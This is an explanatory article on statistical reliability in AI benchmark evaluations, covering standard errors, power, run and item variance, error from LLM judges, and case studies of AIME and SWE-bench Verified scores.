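# Measurement reliability in AI evaluations: how random error hides differences between systems, and what reduces it

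## Random error and the smallest difference a test can detect

An AI evaluation tests an AI system, either a language model or an agent built on one. The system responds to a set of items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests that a safe system should refuse. A grader then scores each answer. The grader can be a person, an automatic check such as a suite of software tests, or another language model, known as an LLM judge. The evaluator averages the scores and usually publishes the average in a ranking of systems.

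Chance has a considerable effect on these averages. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so a second run (one complete pass through the items) produces different answers and a different score. A different but equally good set of items would have suited some systems better and others worse. Another grader would have marked some answers differently. If two systems score two points apart and chance alone moves each score by three, their ranking is little evidence that one is better. Psychologists and examiners met the same problem with human test-takers more than a century ago, and much of the statistics that AI evaluators now use comes from them.

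### True score, random error and bias

Classical test theory, the oldest body of work on the problem, writes an observed score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

A system's true score is the average it would get if the evaluator could repeat the measurement indefinitely. The error is the difference between a single measurement and that average. It varies randomly, raising some measurements and lowering others, and averages zero over many repetitions.

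Bias is error that repeats on every run. If the answer key contains a mistake, a system loses the same point each time, and an LLM judge that favours whichever answer it reads first will keep doing so. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares bias to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Repeating the test cannot expose bias, because every run contains the same error. The "true score" as defined above includes bias, so the term suggests more accuracy than it should.

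Evaluators can sometimes turn bias into random error. If a coin toss decides which answer the judge reads first, the judge's preference for one position helps each system about equally often, and averaging removes most of its effect.

### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable difference

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that endless measurement would give. On a test with pass/fail items it follows from the pass rate p and the number of items n:

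standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, which gives an interval from 66% to 74%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

The gap between two systems' scores carries the random error of both. When the systems answer separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), about 1.4 times the error of either score alone. If two systems with true accuracies of 70% and 73% each answer 500 separate items, the standard error of the 3-point gap is 2.9 points. Evaluators usually accept a gap as real at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.6 points here. This threshold limits false alarms, because two equal systems would show a gap that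 large only one time in twenty.

The threshold also makes it easy to miss a real difference. Power is the probability that an evaluation detects a real difference of a given size. In this example it is 18%, so the evaluator would miss the difference more than four times in five. About one time in seven, the weaker system would score higher.

Researchers commonly ask for 80% power. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For that point to reach the threshold, the true gap must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of items per system gives

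n = 2.80² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550

Detecting a gap half as large, 1.5 points, would take about 14,400 items per system. Tests of agents are far smaller. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that the leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 items.

An evaluator who already has a test can solve the same equation for the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that the test can distinguish from chance. This number is reported either with or without a power requirement. Wang calculates it without one for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two systems near 50%, compared on unpaired scores, a gap must reach 11 points to count as significant. But a system with a true lead of exactly 11 points would show a significant gap only half the time. Requiring 80% power raises the minimum to about 15.5 points.

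### Items, runs and gradings

Adding items always reduces random error, but it is often the most expensive way to do so. An evaluator has to know where the error comes from to tell whether a cheaper method would be enough.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, splits it in two. Each item has some average score that the system would get over many attempts, and these averages differ from item to item. Their spread is the item-sampling variance, which arises because the evaluator happened to pick these items and not others like them. The system also answers the same item differently from run to run, and that is the run variance. Together they give

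variance of the average = (item-sampling variance + run variance / runs) / items

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding runs reduces only the contribution of the run variance, while adding items reduces the contribution of everything inside the brackets. Miller illustrates the difference with a test on which the system's chance of passing an item is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The item-sampling variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

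Repeated grading adds one more layer. If a grader would sometimes give the same answer a different score on a second reading, the formula becomes

variance of the average = (item-sampling variance + (run variance + grading variance / gradings per answer) / runs) / items

Grading the same answer again reduces only the grading variance, the innermost term in the formula. Running the system again and grading the new answer reduces both the run variance and the grading variance, so it is the better choice when answers are easy to produce. Repeated grading is worthwhile when an agent needs hours to produce an answer that takes seconds to grade, or when the grader is very erratic. The formula also assumes that grading errors are independent from one answer to the next. If a judge consistently favors one system's style, the resulting system-by-judge disagreement stays outside the brackets, and adding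 items does not reduce it.

Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their choice of words is, and at zero they give nearly the same answer every time. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce run variance. If a system answers true/false items with the evenly spread chances of the example above, then at temperature zero every chance above one half becomes a certain pass and every chance below it a certain failure. Run variance disappears, but item-sampling variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, show the same pattern. Run variance dominates at a temperature of 0.8 and item-sampling variance at 0.2, with about the same total. A lower temperature can also change the average score, which replaces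 random error with bias.

The formula assumes that items are independent, and many tests have fewer independent items than their size suggests. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the one from the simple formula (1.34 against 0.44). On MGSM, which translates the same arithmetic problems into several languages, it was nearly twice the simple formula's figure. On a third test, RACE-H, the two were nearly the same, so an evaluator has to compute the correct standard error to know whether the difference matters for a given test.

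The split also helps in judging Miller's suggestion that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 items. Miller bases this on a calculation that detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes 969 items in a paired comparison, where both systems answer the same items and their shared difficulty cancels. Miller's stated assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the systems) actually give the item-by-item difference a variance of 1/12, not the paper's 1/9, which lowers the requirement to about 730. A larger problem is that the example sets run variance to zero. With a run variance of 1/6 for each system and only a single run, the requirement rises to about 3,600. A thousand items is therefore a sensible target only if the evaluator also averages away most of the run variance.

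### These items, or items like these

Whether item-sampling variance counts as error depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance on exactly these items or on the wider range of similar questions that the test represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

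For exactly these items, the choice of items involves no chance, since the evaluator has no interest in any others. Only run variance and grading variance count. For items like these, item-sampling variance counts as well. With 200 items and the evenly spread difficulties of Miller's example, and a grader that makes no errors, the standard errors in points are:

| Runs | Exactly these items | Items like these |
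|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Without limit | 0 | 2.0 |

Ten runs give a quite precise score on these 200 items but a much less precise estimate of the ability behind it. An error bar based on the scatter of the ten averages applies only to the score on these items, so it is too small for anyone who reads the score as a measure of ability.

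Wang gives an example in which two systems answer 100 true/false questions, and each system gives the same answers every time it is run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second system is better on these 100 questions, with no random error in the comparison, but this is almost no evidence that it is better on similar questions, because a different draw of 100 would typically change either count by about 5.

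The same thing happens with real systems. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work by Keller and colleagues, compares intervals for language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The announcement also warns of the opposite error, making intervals too wide. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the item scores by the square root of the number of scores, does this for benchmark accuracy, although it suits generalized accuracy.

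Most published claims are about ability, for example that one system writes better code than another or reasons better about chemistry. Such claims require the wider target. The narrow one fits a few situations, such as a driving-theory test with published questions (Wang's example) or a list of open research problems that matter in themselves. But the formula for the wider target treats the items as a random draw from what Miller describes as a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population. In practice, authors write items, collect them from exams or keep the ones that current systems fail. The standard error for "items like these" is accurate only to the extent that this selection resembles a random draw, and no calculation on the scores can check how close that resemblance is.

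### Reliability depends on who takes the test

Test theory often expresses error on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the systems measured:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies test theory to the scoring of machine-written text, uses this definition and takes the true variance across the models being compared. The denominator therefore depends on the group of models as well as on the test.

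Suppose every score on a test has a standard error of 2 points, so the error variance is 4. One evaluator gives the test to a mix of old and new systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. Another evaluator gives the same test only to the leading systems, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and reliability drops to 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.50. The minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × 1.41 × 2, or 7.9 points, in both groups, because it depends only on the error in the two scores being compared.

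Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, attributes a long-running confusion in psychology to two meanings of reliability. Researchers think of reliability as the amount of noise in a measurement (absolute reliability), but they compute a ratio that also depends on how much people differ (relative reliability). Noise of 30 milliseconds in a reaction time is large if people differ by 5 milliseconds and small if they differ by 200. When the people measured vary more, relative reliability rises, but the power to detect an average effect in the group falls because their differences add to the scatter around the average. A comparison of two named AI systems is simpler because the spread of the other systems does not affect it.

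Low reliability matters for comparisons between groups as well as for rankings. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* criticises psychologists who dismiss poor reliability when they compare groups, and argues that it is just as relevant there. The equivalent in AI would be comparing open-weight systems as a class with proprietary ones. Measurement error widens the spread of scores within each class, so the difference between the classes looks smaller relative to that spread.

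A published reliability is still useful if the spread of scores comes with it, because the two together give back the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation of the observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a test with a standard deviation of 5 points and a seemingly high reliability of 0.90. The standard error is 1.58 points, so the 95% interval around one system's score extends about 3.2 points either way. The difference between two systems' scores includes the error in both, so it must exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power, meaning the true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, is about 6.3 points.

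### Predicting the effect of a longer test

An evaluator can use the reliability of an existing test to predict the reliability of a longer version before writing any new items. Spearman and Brown each published the formula for this in 1910, and it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

Call the reliability of the existing test r, and measure variance in units that make the total equal to 1. The true variance is then r and the error variance 1 − r. Now make the test n times longer and average over all the items. The true variance stays at r, because the systems are the same. The error variance falls to (1 − r) / n, because independent errors average out. The new reliability is

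r / (r + (1 − r) / n)

and multiplying top and bottom by n gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The Stanford chapter gives the example of a test of 50 items with a reliability of 0.80. At 100 items n is 2, and the formula gives 1.60 / 1.80, or 0.89. At 200 items it gives 3.20 / 3.40, or 0.94. Reaching 0.95 would take about 240 items and reaching 0.99 about 1,240. The gains in reliability shrink because the scale ends at 1. Between 50 and 200 items, the standard error still halves, and so does the smallest gap that the test can detect.

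The formula assumes that the new items are like the old ones. Suppose the 50-item test gains 50 items that every system passes. These add equally to every system's number of correct answers, so they don't help distinguish the systems. When scores are expressed as percentages, true variance and error variance shrink in the same proportion, and reliability stays at 0.80 instead of rising to the 0.89 the formula predicts.

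Textbooks usually say that the Spearman-Brown formula requires the parts of a test to be parallel, meaning that they have identical true scores and identical error variances. Hardly any real items meet this requirement. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) shows that weaker assumptions are enough for long tests. If old and new items are drawn at random from the same pool and their errors are independent, the formula holds approximately as the test grows, even when the items require many different abilities. In Ellis's simulations, short tests that mixed several abilities tended to show too high a reliability, so forecasts based on them overestimated the reliability of the longer test. Many agent evaluations are both short and mixed, so a forecast of how reliable a longer version would be is probably too high.

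### Graders that make mistakes

A pass/fail grader can err by failing a correct answer or passing a wrong one. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes LLM judges with the equivalent medical terms sensitivity, which is the true-positive rate, and specificity, which is the share of wrong answers the judge fails.

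The pass rate that such a grader reports is a mixture of correct answers that it passed and wrong answers that it passed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation, which in the present terms reads

judged pass rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true pass rate

Write this out for two systems and subtract. The false-positive rate at the front cancels, and what remains is

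judged gap = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true gap

On average, the measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by a factor that is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that tosses a coin.

If a grader is right on 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, the gap between the systems at 70% and 73% is multiplied by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The judged pass rates are 66% and 68.4%, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, and the number of items needed for 80% power rises from about 3,550 per system to about 6,000. Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap, since the number needed grows with one over the square of the factor. The rest comes from the pass rates moving towards 50%, where pass/fail scores vary most. With a grader that is right only 75% of the time, the factor is 0.5 and each system needs about 16,600 items.

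Factors that low do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judge two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The factor was between 0.40 and 0.67 on mathematics and between 0.09 and 0.53 on biology.

Repeated grading can raise the factor if the grader's mistakes are independent between readings. The majority verdict from three readings by the 90% grader would be right 97% of the time, which would raise the factor to 0.94. Averaging the three verdicts instead would make the score steadier but leave the factor at 0.8. Neither method helps if the grader misreads the same answers the same way every time.

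The shrinkage formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for both systems, which was far from true in Fiedler's biology results. With Mistral Large as the grader, the factor was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3 points behind. This error is bias, so more questions of the same kind would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Removing the bias requires correcting for grader error with answers that people have labelled. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both systems increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

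## AIME: thirty problems and many repeated runs

The Mathematical Association of America holds the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) each year for strong high-school students, as a qualifier for the national olympiad. The exam has two papers of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Evaluators usually combine the papers into one 30-problem test, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

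The exam suited the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024, language models that write out long working before they answer. Its problems take several steps, and a blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right. A program can grade an answer by comparing two numbers, so there is almost no grading error. Each year's exam also supplies problems that were not in the training data of existing systems. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists AIME among the tests that developers commonly report when they release a major model.

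AIME has since become too easy for the leading systems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 97% on AIME 2026, about one problem short of full marks. They have dropped the exam from MathArena, their ranking of systems on mathematics, and replaced it with three tests built from recent research papers. ArXivMath asks for exact answers, BrokenArXiv checks whether a system claims to have proved a false statement, and ArXivLean requires proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leads the new ranking with an expected score of 80.6% across the three. AIME is still useful for testing smaller systems and new training methods, and developers still report scores on it, as in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

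### Variation between runs

In early 2025 many research groups announced gains from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers, and often used AIME 2024 scores as part of their evidence. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how steady such scores were in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine openly available models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the widest variation on AIME 2024.

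The upper figure, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation. If a system answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, which occurs when the system has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The 15 points are probably the difference between a system's lowest and highest runs. In the study's later results on AIME 2024, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points, which is still large. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs of the same system typically differ by five or six points.

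Larger systems vary about as much. Abdin and colleagues ran several of them 50 times on AIME 2025. Scores ranged from about 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (standard deviation 5.8 points) and from 70% to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini (4.9 points). Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors. Average scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and up to 6 for R1-Distill-7B. Part of this is ordinary run variance. If each average covers ten runs, as elsewhere in the study, its standard error is about 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even if hardware had no effect. The 6-point difference is therefore weak evidence that hardware affects scores, and the 8-point difference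 is somewhat stronger evidence.

Differences in settings distort comparisons between published scores more. The groups in the study used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 runs. Changing the temperature alone moved a model's average by up to 15 points. This error is a bias because an unsuitable temperature lowers the score every time.

### Re-testing the claimed gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested the published models with the same software and the same type of machine, using ten runs for each AIME exam and the best settings for each model. Many of the claimed improvements were over R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. The small model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Several groups had trained it further with reinforcement learning, but their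 improvements were within the original model's random variation between runs. The developers of OpenRS, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but the re-test showed no significant gain.

The range of single runs is a crude yardstick, because an average of ten runs is about three times as steady as one run. The published averages and standard deviations allow a sharper comparison. Each model's lead over R1-Distill-1.5B, in points and with its standard error in brackets, works out as:

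| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 (2.1) | 2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

DeepScaleR clearly leads in both years, which agrees with the study's conclusion that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. FastCuRL clearly leads on the 2024 problems, but its lead on the 2025 problems is doubtful. STILL-3 leads only on the 2024 problems, and chance could explain the other differences.

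Hochlehnert and colleagues attributed the smaller gains on AIME 2025 to overfitting, meaning that the training suited the 2024 problems in particular. The evidence is weak for single models in the table. For example, FastCuRL's lead shrank by 2.9 points, and the standard error of that change is also 2.9. The evidence is stronger for LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, which led its base model by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and trailed it by 0.9 on AIME 2025.

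This pattern can arise even if a model has memorised nothing. For example, Abdin and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning and kept the version that scored best on AIME 2024. Selecting this way favours versions that happen to suit those 30 problems. The advantage remains however many times anyone reruns AIME 2024, but disappears on a new exam.

Thirty problems are plenty to detect an improvement of about 40 points despite the noise. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, while OpenThinker2, which its developers had trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 53.0%.

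### Averaging 16, 32 or 64 runs

The usual remedy is to run the system many times and publish the average. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives the standard deviation of such averages on AIME 2024 as 1.8 points for 16 runs, 1.2 for 32 and 0.7 for 64. These figures imply that a single run has a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points, and that the spread shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs.

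Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommended at least ten. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) recommends at least 64, after an experiment in which a small model answered each AIME 2025 problem 512 times. The researchers repeatedly sampled from these answers to see how much averages over different numbers of runs would vary. Averages of 16 runs spanned several points and averages of 32 were still noisy, while averages of 128 were tightly concentrated. Practice also varied in 2026, when *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* used 32 runs and the A.X K2 report used eight.

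The number of runs needed depends on the gap the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose each system's score has a standard deviation of 6 points from run to run. To detect a gap on these thirty problems with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 23 runs of each system if the gap is 5 points and about 63 if it is 3 points. Ten runs of each are enough only for gaps of about 7.5 points or more.

### What repetition leaves

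These calculations leave out item-sampling variance. Consider a system that answers half of all AIME-like problems correctly. A single run on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, as a measure of that ability. If half of the variance lies between problems, item-sampling variance and run variance are 0.125 each, and the standard errors in points are:

| Runs | Exactly these 30 problems | Problems like these |
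|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Without limit | 0 | 6.5 |

The middle column is close to what Liu and colleagues measured. The right-hand column barely changes after 16 runs. Even with unlimited runs, the 95% interval for the system's ability would be about 37% to 63%.

The assumption that half of the variance lies between problems is realistic, and if anything it overstates how much repeated runs help. On a pass/fail test, the variance between problems and the variance between runs add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the average score. The spread of scores across runs gives the run variance, so an evaluator can calculate the split from published results. In the 50 runs by Abdin and colleagues, run variance is 27% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, 40% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 50% for o3-mini. Even with unlimited runs, the standard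 errors would be 7.1, 7.0 and 4.9 points, respectively.

Repeated runs helped even less on a programming test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent coding problems to 16 models, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. They calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the interval around a score by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average away. However, they used a temperature of 0.3, and reasoning models usually run at 0.6 to 1.0, where variation between runs tends to be larger.

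Zhou and colleagues also describe the common mistake of treating every answer as if it came from a separate problem. For 32 runs of AIME, that means 960 answers, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points at a 50% pass rate. In the example above, the correct standard error is 1.1 points for these exact problems and 6.6 points for problems like these. The resulting interval is somewhat too wide in the first case and about a quarter of the correct width in the second.

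The remaining 6.5 points do not matter if the evaluator only wants to know how a system does on that exam, for instance whether it would have reached the qualifying score in 2025.

The choice of problems matters when the claim is about mathematical ability. R1-Distill-7B averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025, each over ten runs. Two random draws of 30 problems would often differ by that much, because the standard error of such a gap is more than 9 points. The 2025 problems may have been harder, and Abdin and colleagues found large differences between years when they ran systems on exams going back to 1983. A paired comparison of two systems removes some of this error, but some problems will still be unusually easy or hard for each system.

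### Altered problems and new ones

One way to lengthen the exam is to change the numbers in its problems. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) replaced constants with variables, worked out by hand how the answer depends on them, and generated up to five versions of each problem. They could do this for 24 of 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 25 of 30 in AIME 2025, producing tests of 126 and 130 questions.

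The paper reports two scores. The loose score is the average over all versions, while the strict score credits a problem only if the system solves every version. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 91.8% on the original AIME 2024, 89.0% on the loose score and 78.1% on the strict score. The paper emphasises the strict results, in which some small models lost more than two-thirds of their original score. But a strict score would be lower even without memorisation. If a system has an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions, it solves all five only 59% of the time.

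The loose score is the fairer comparison with the original exam, and by that measure the results are mixed. On AIME 2024, Light-R1-7B-DS went from 40.8% to 40.6% and DAPO-Qwen-32B from 51.7% to 50.9%, but Oat-Zero-7B fell from 34.0% to 22.3%. A large drop suggests that a model had memorised answers or learned patterns tied to the original numbers, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

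Yao and colleagues found that their altered versions also made scores steadier. For Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on AIME 2025, the standard deviation fell from 3.8 points to 1.6 on the loose score. Averaging five ordinary runs of the original problems would have reduced it by roughly the same amount, to about 1.7.

Altered versions of a problem share a method. In one AIME 2024 problem, a player picks four of ten lottery numbers, and the altered versions have up to twenty numbers to choose from. A system will probably solve all of these versions or none, depending on whether it can count the winning draws. Results on several questions about one reading passage tend to be related in the same way.

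If changing the numbers leaves a problem's difficulty unchanged, using five versions of each of the 30 problems reduces the standard error in the earlier example from 9.1 points to 7.1. With 150 unrelated problems, it would be 4.1. If the numbers do affect difficulty, the standard error is between those two values. Altered problems are a useful check for memorised answers, which are a source of bias, but they do little to reduce item-sampling variance.

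Pooling several years of the exam increases the number of distinct problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) combines 120 AIME problems and calculates its intervals by resampling whole problems, so the intervals reflect item-sampling variance. In the example, 120 problems with unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 3.2 points, half that of a single year. However, older problems are more likely to be in a system's training data. With two years' worth of problems, 59 in total, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) still reports intervals of about ±13 to 16 points and treats its AIME results as descriptive only.

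MathArena's replacements for AIME get new problems regularly, with monthly editions of ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv and quarterly editions of ArXivLean. Only recent editions count towards the ranking, to limit memorisation, so the tests are fairly short, at 157, 163 and 53 questions respectively. On ArXivLean, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that better coding may explain Opus's lead. The gap is six theorems, or 11 points, with a standard error of 9.5 points if the scores are treated as unpaired, so it could easily be due to the choice of theorems.

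## SWE-bench Verified: comparing coding agents task by task

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks for coding agents. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project resolved on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Automatic tests grade the change. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is solved, while others check that everything else still works. The agent never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

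The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with tasks from 12 projects. Some of its descriptions were vague, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and published the 500 best in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark, 93 developers took part. The new version became the standard test of coding agents, and model developers reported scores on it in most major releases.

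### OpenAI's withdrawal of support

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description left out. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

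The other reason is contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public, and some of them were in models' training data. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this, all three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes from memory.

Scores have since risen a lot. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking, last updated in September 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. Opus 5 must therefore have solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. This could be because it remembered the published fixes or because it is good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, and we can't tell which from the scores.

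Both faults are forms of bias. A task that no agent can pass lowers all scores equally, so it doesn't change the gaps between them. When an agent can pass a task only by remembering the fix, the task favours that agent, and repeating the test doesn't remove the advantage.

OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It then audited that one too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the retraction to July 2026 and points out that developers still publish scores on these benchmarks, with footnotes about memorisation. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an average of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified over five runs. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified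 "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because the leading models score too close to the maximum. SWE-bench Pro and other successors also use a few hundred tasks and automatic tests, so they probably have similar random error.

### Ten runs of each agent

Most papers on coding agents report a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such a score depends on luck. They combined three openly available models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it. They tested each combination at the temperature its developers use and at zero, which gave twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total.

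Depending on the agent, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B on the R2E-Gym scaffold, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. These ranges overstate the typical difference between two runs, because the gap between the extremes tends to grow with the number of runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two single runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4.2 points one time in twenty. Chance alone can easily produce the improvements of two or three points that many papers report.

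The agents in the study scored between 16% and 64%, far below the current leaders. Scores near 100% can vary less from run to run. At 96% on 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed 0.9 points.

### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory every run should be identical. But Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the usual temperatures. Scores varied more at zero in four of the six combinations and less in none. These results are good evidence that scores still vary at temperature zero, but only weak evidence that they vary more than at the usual temperatures, because ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

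Rounding is part of the cause. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups the requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model picks.

That token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute every later token. At temperature zero, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs on the nano-agent scaffold first differed at token 56, compared with token 5 at temperature 1.0. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 32 and 9. In one task from the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then proposed searching for a particular class, and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the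 wrong place and broke the file. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because small differences between runs have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones, and runs that diverge early often end the same way. DeepSWE-preview's runs on R2E-Gym nearly always took different routes, yet the researchers estimated that five attempts would all succeed on 15.5% of tasks and all fail on 47.1%, leaving only 37% with mixed results.

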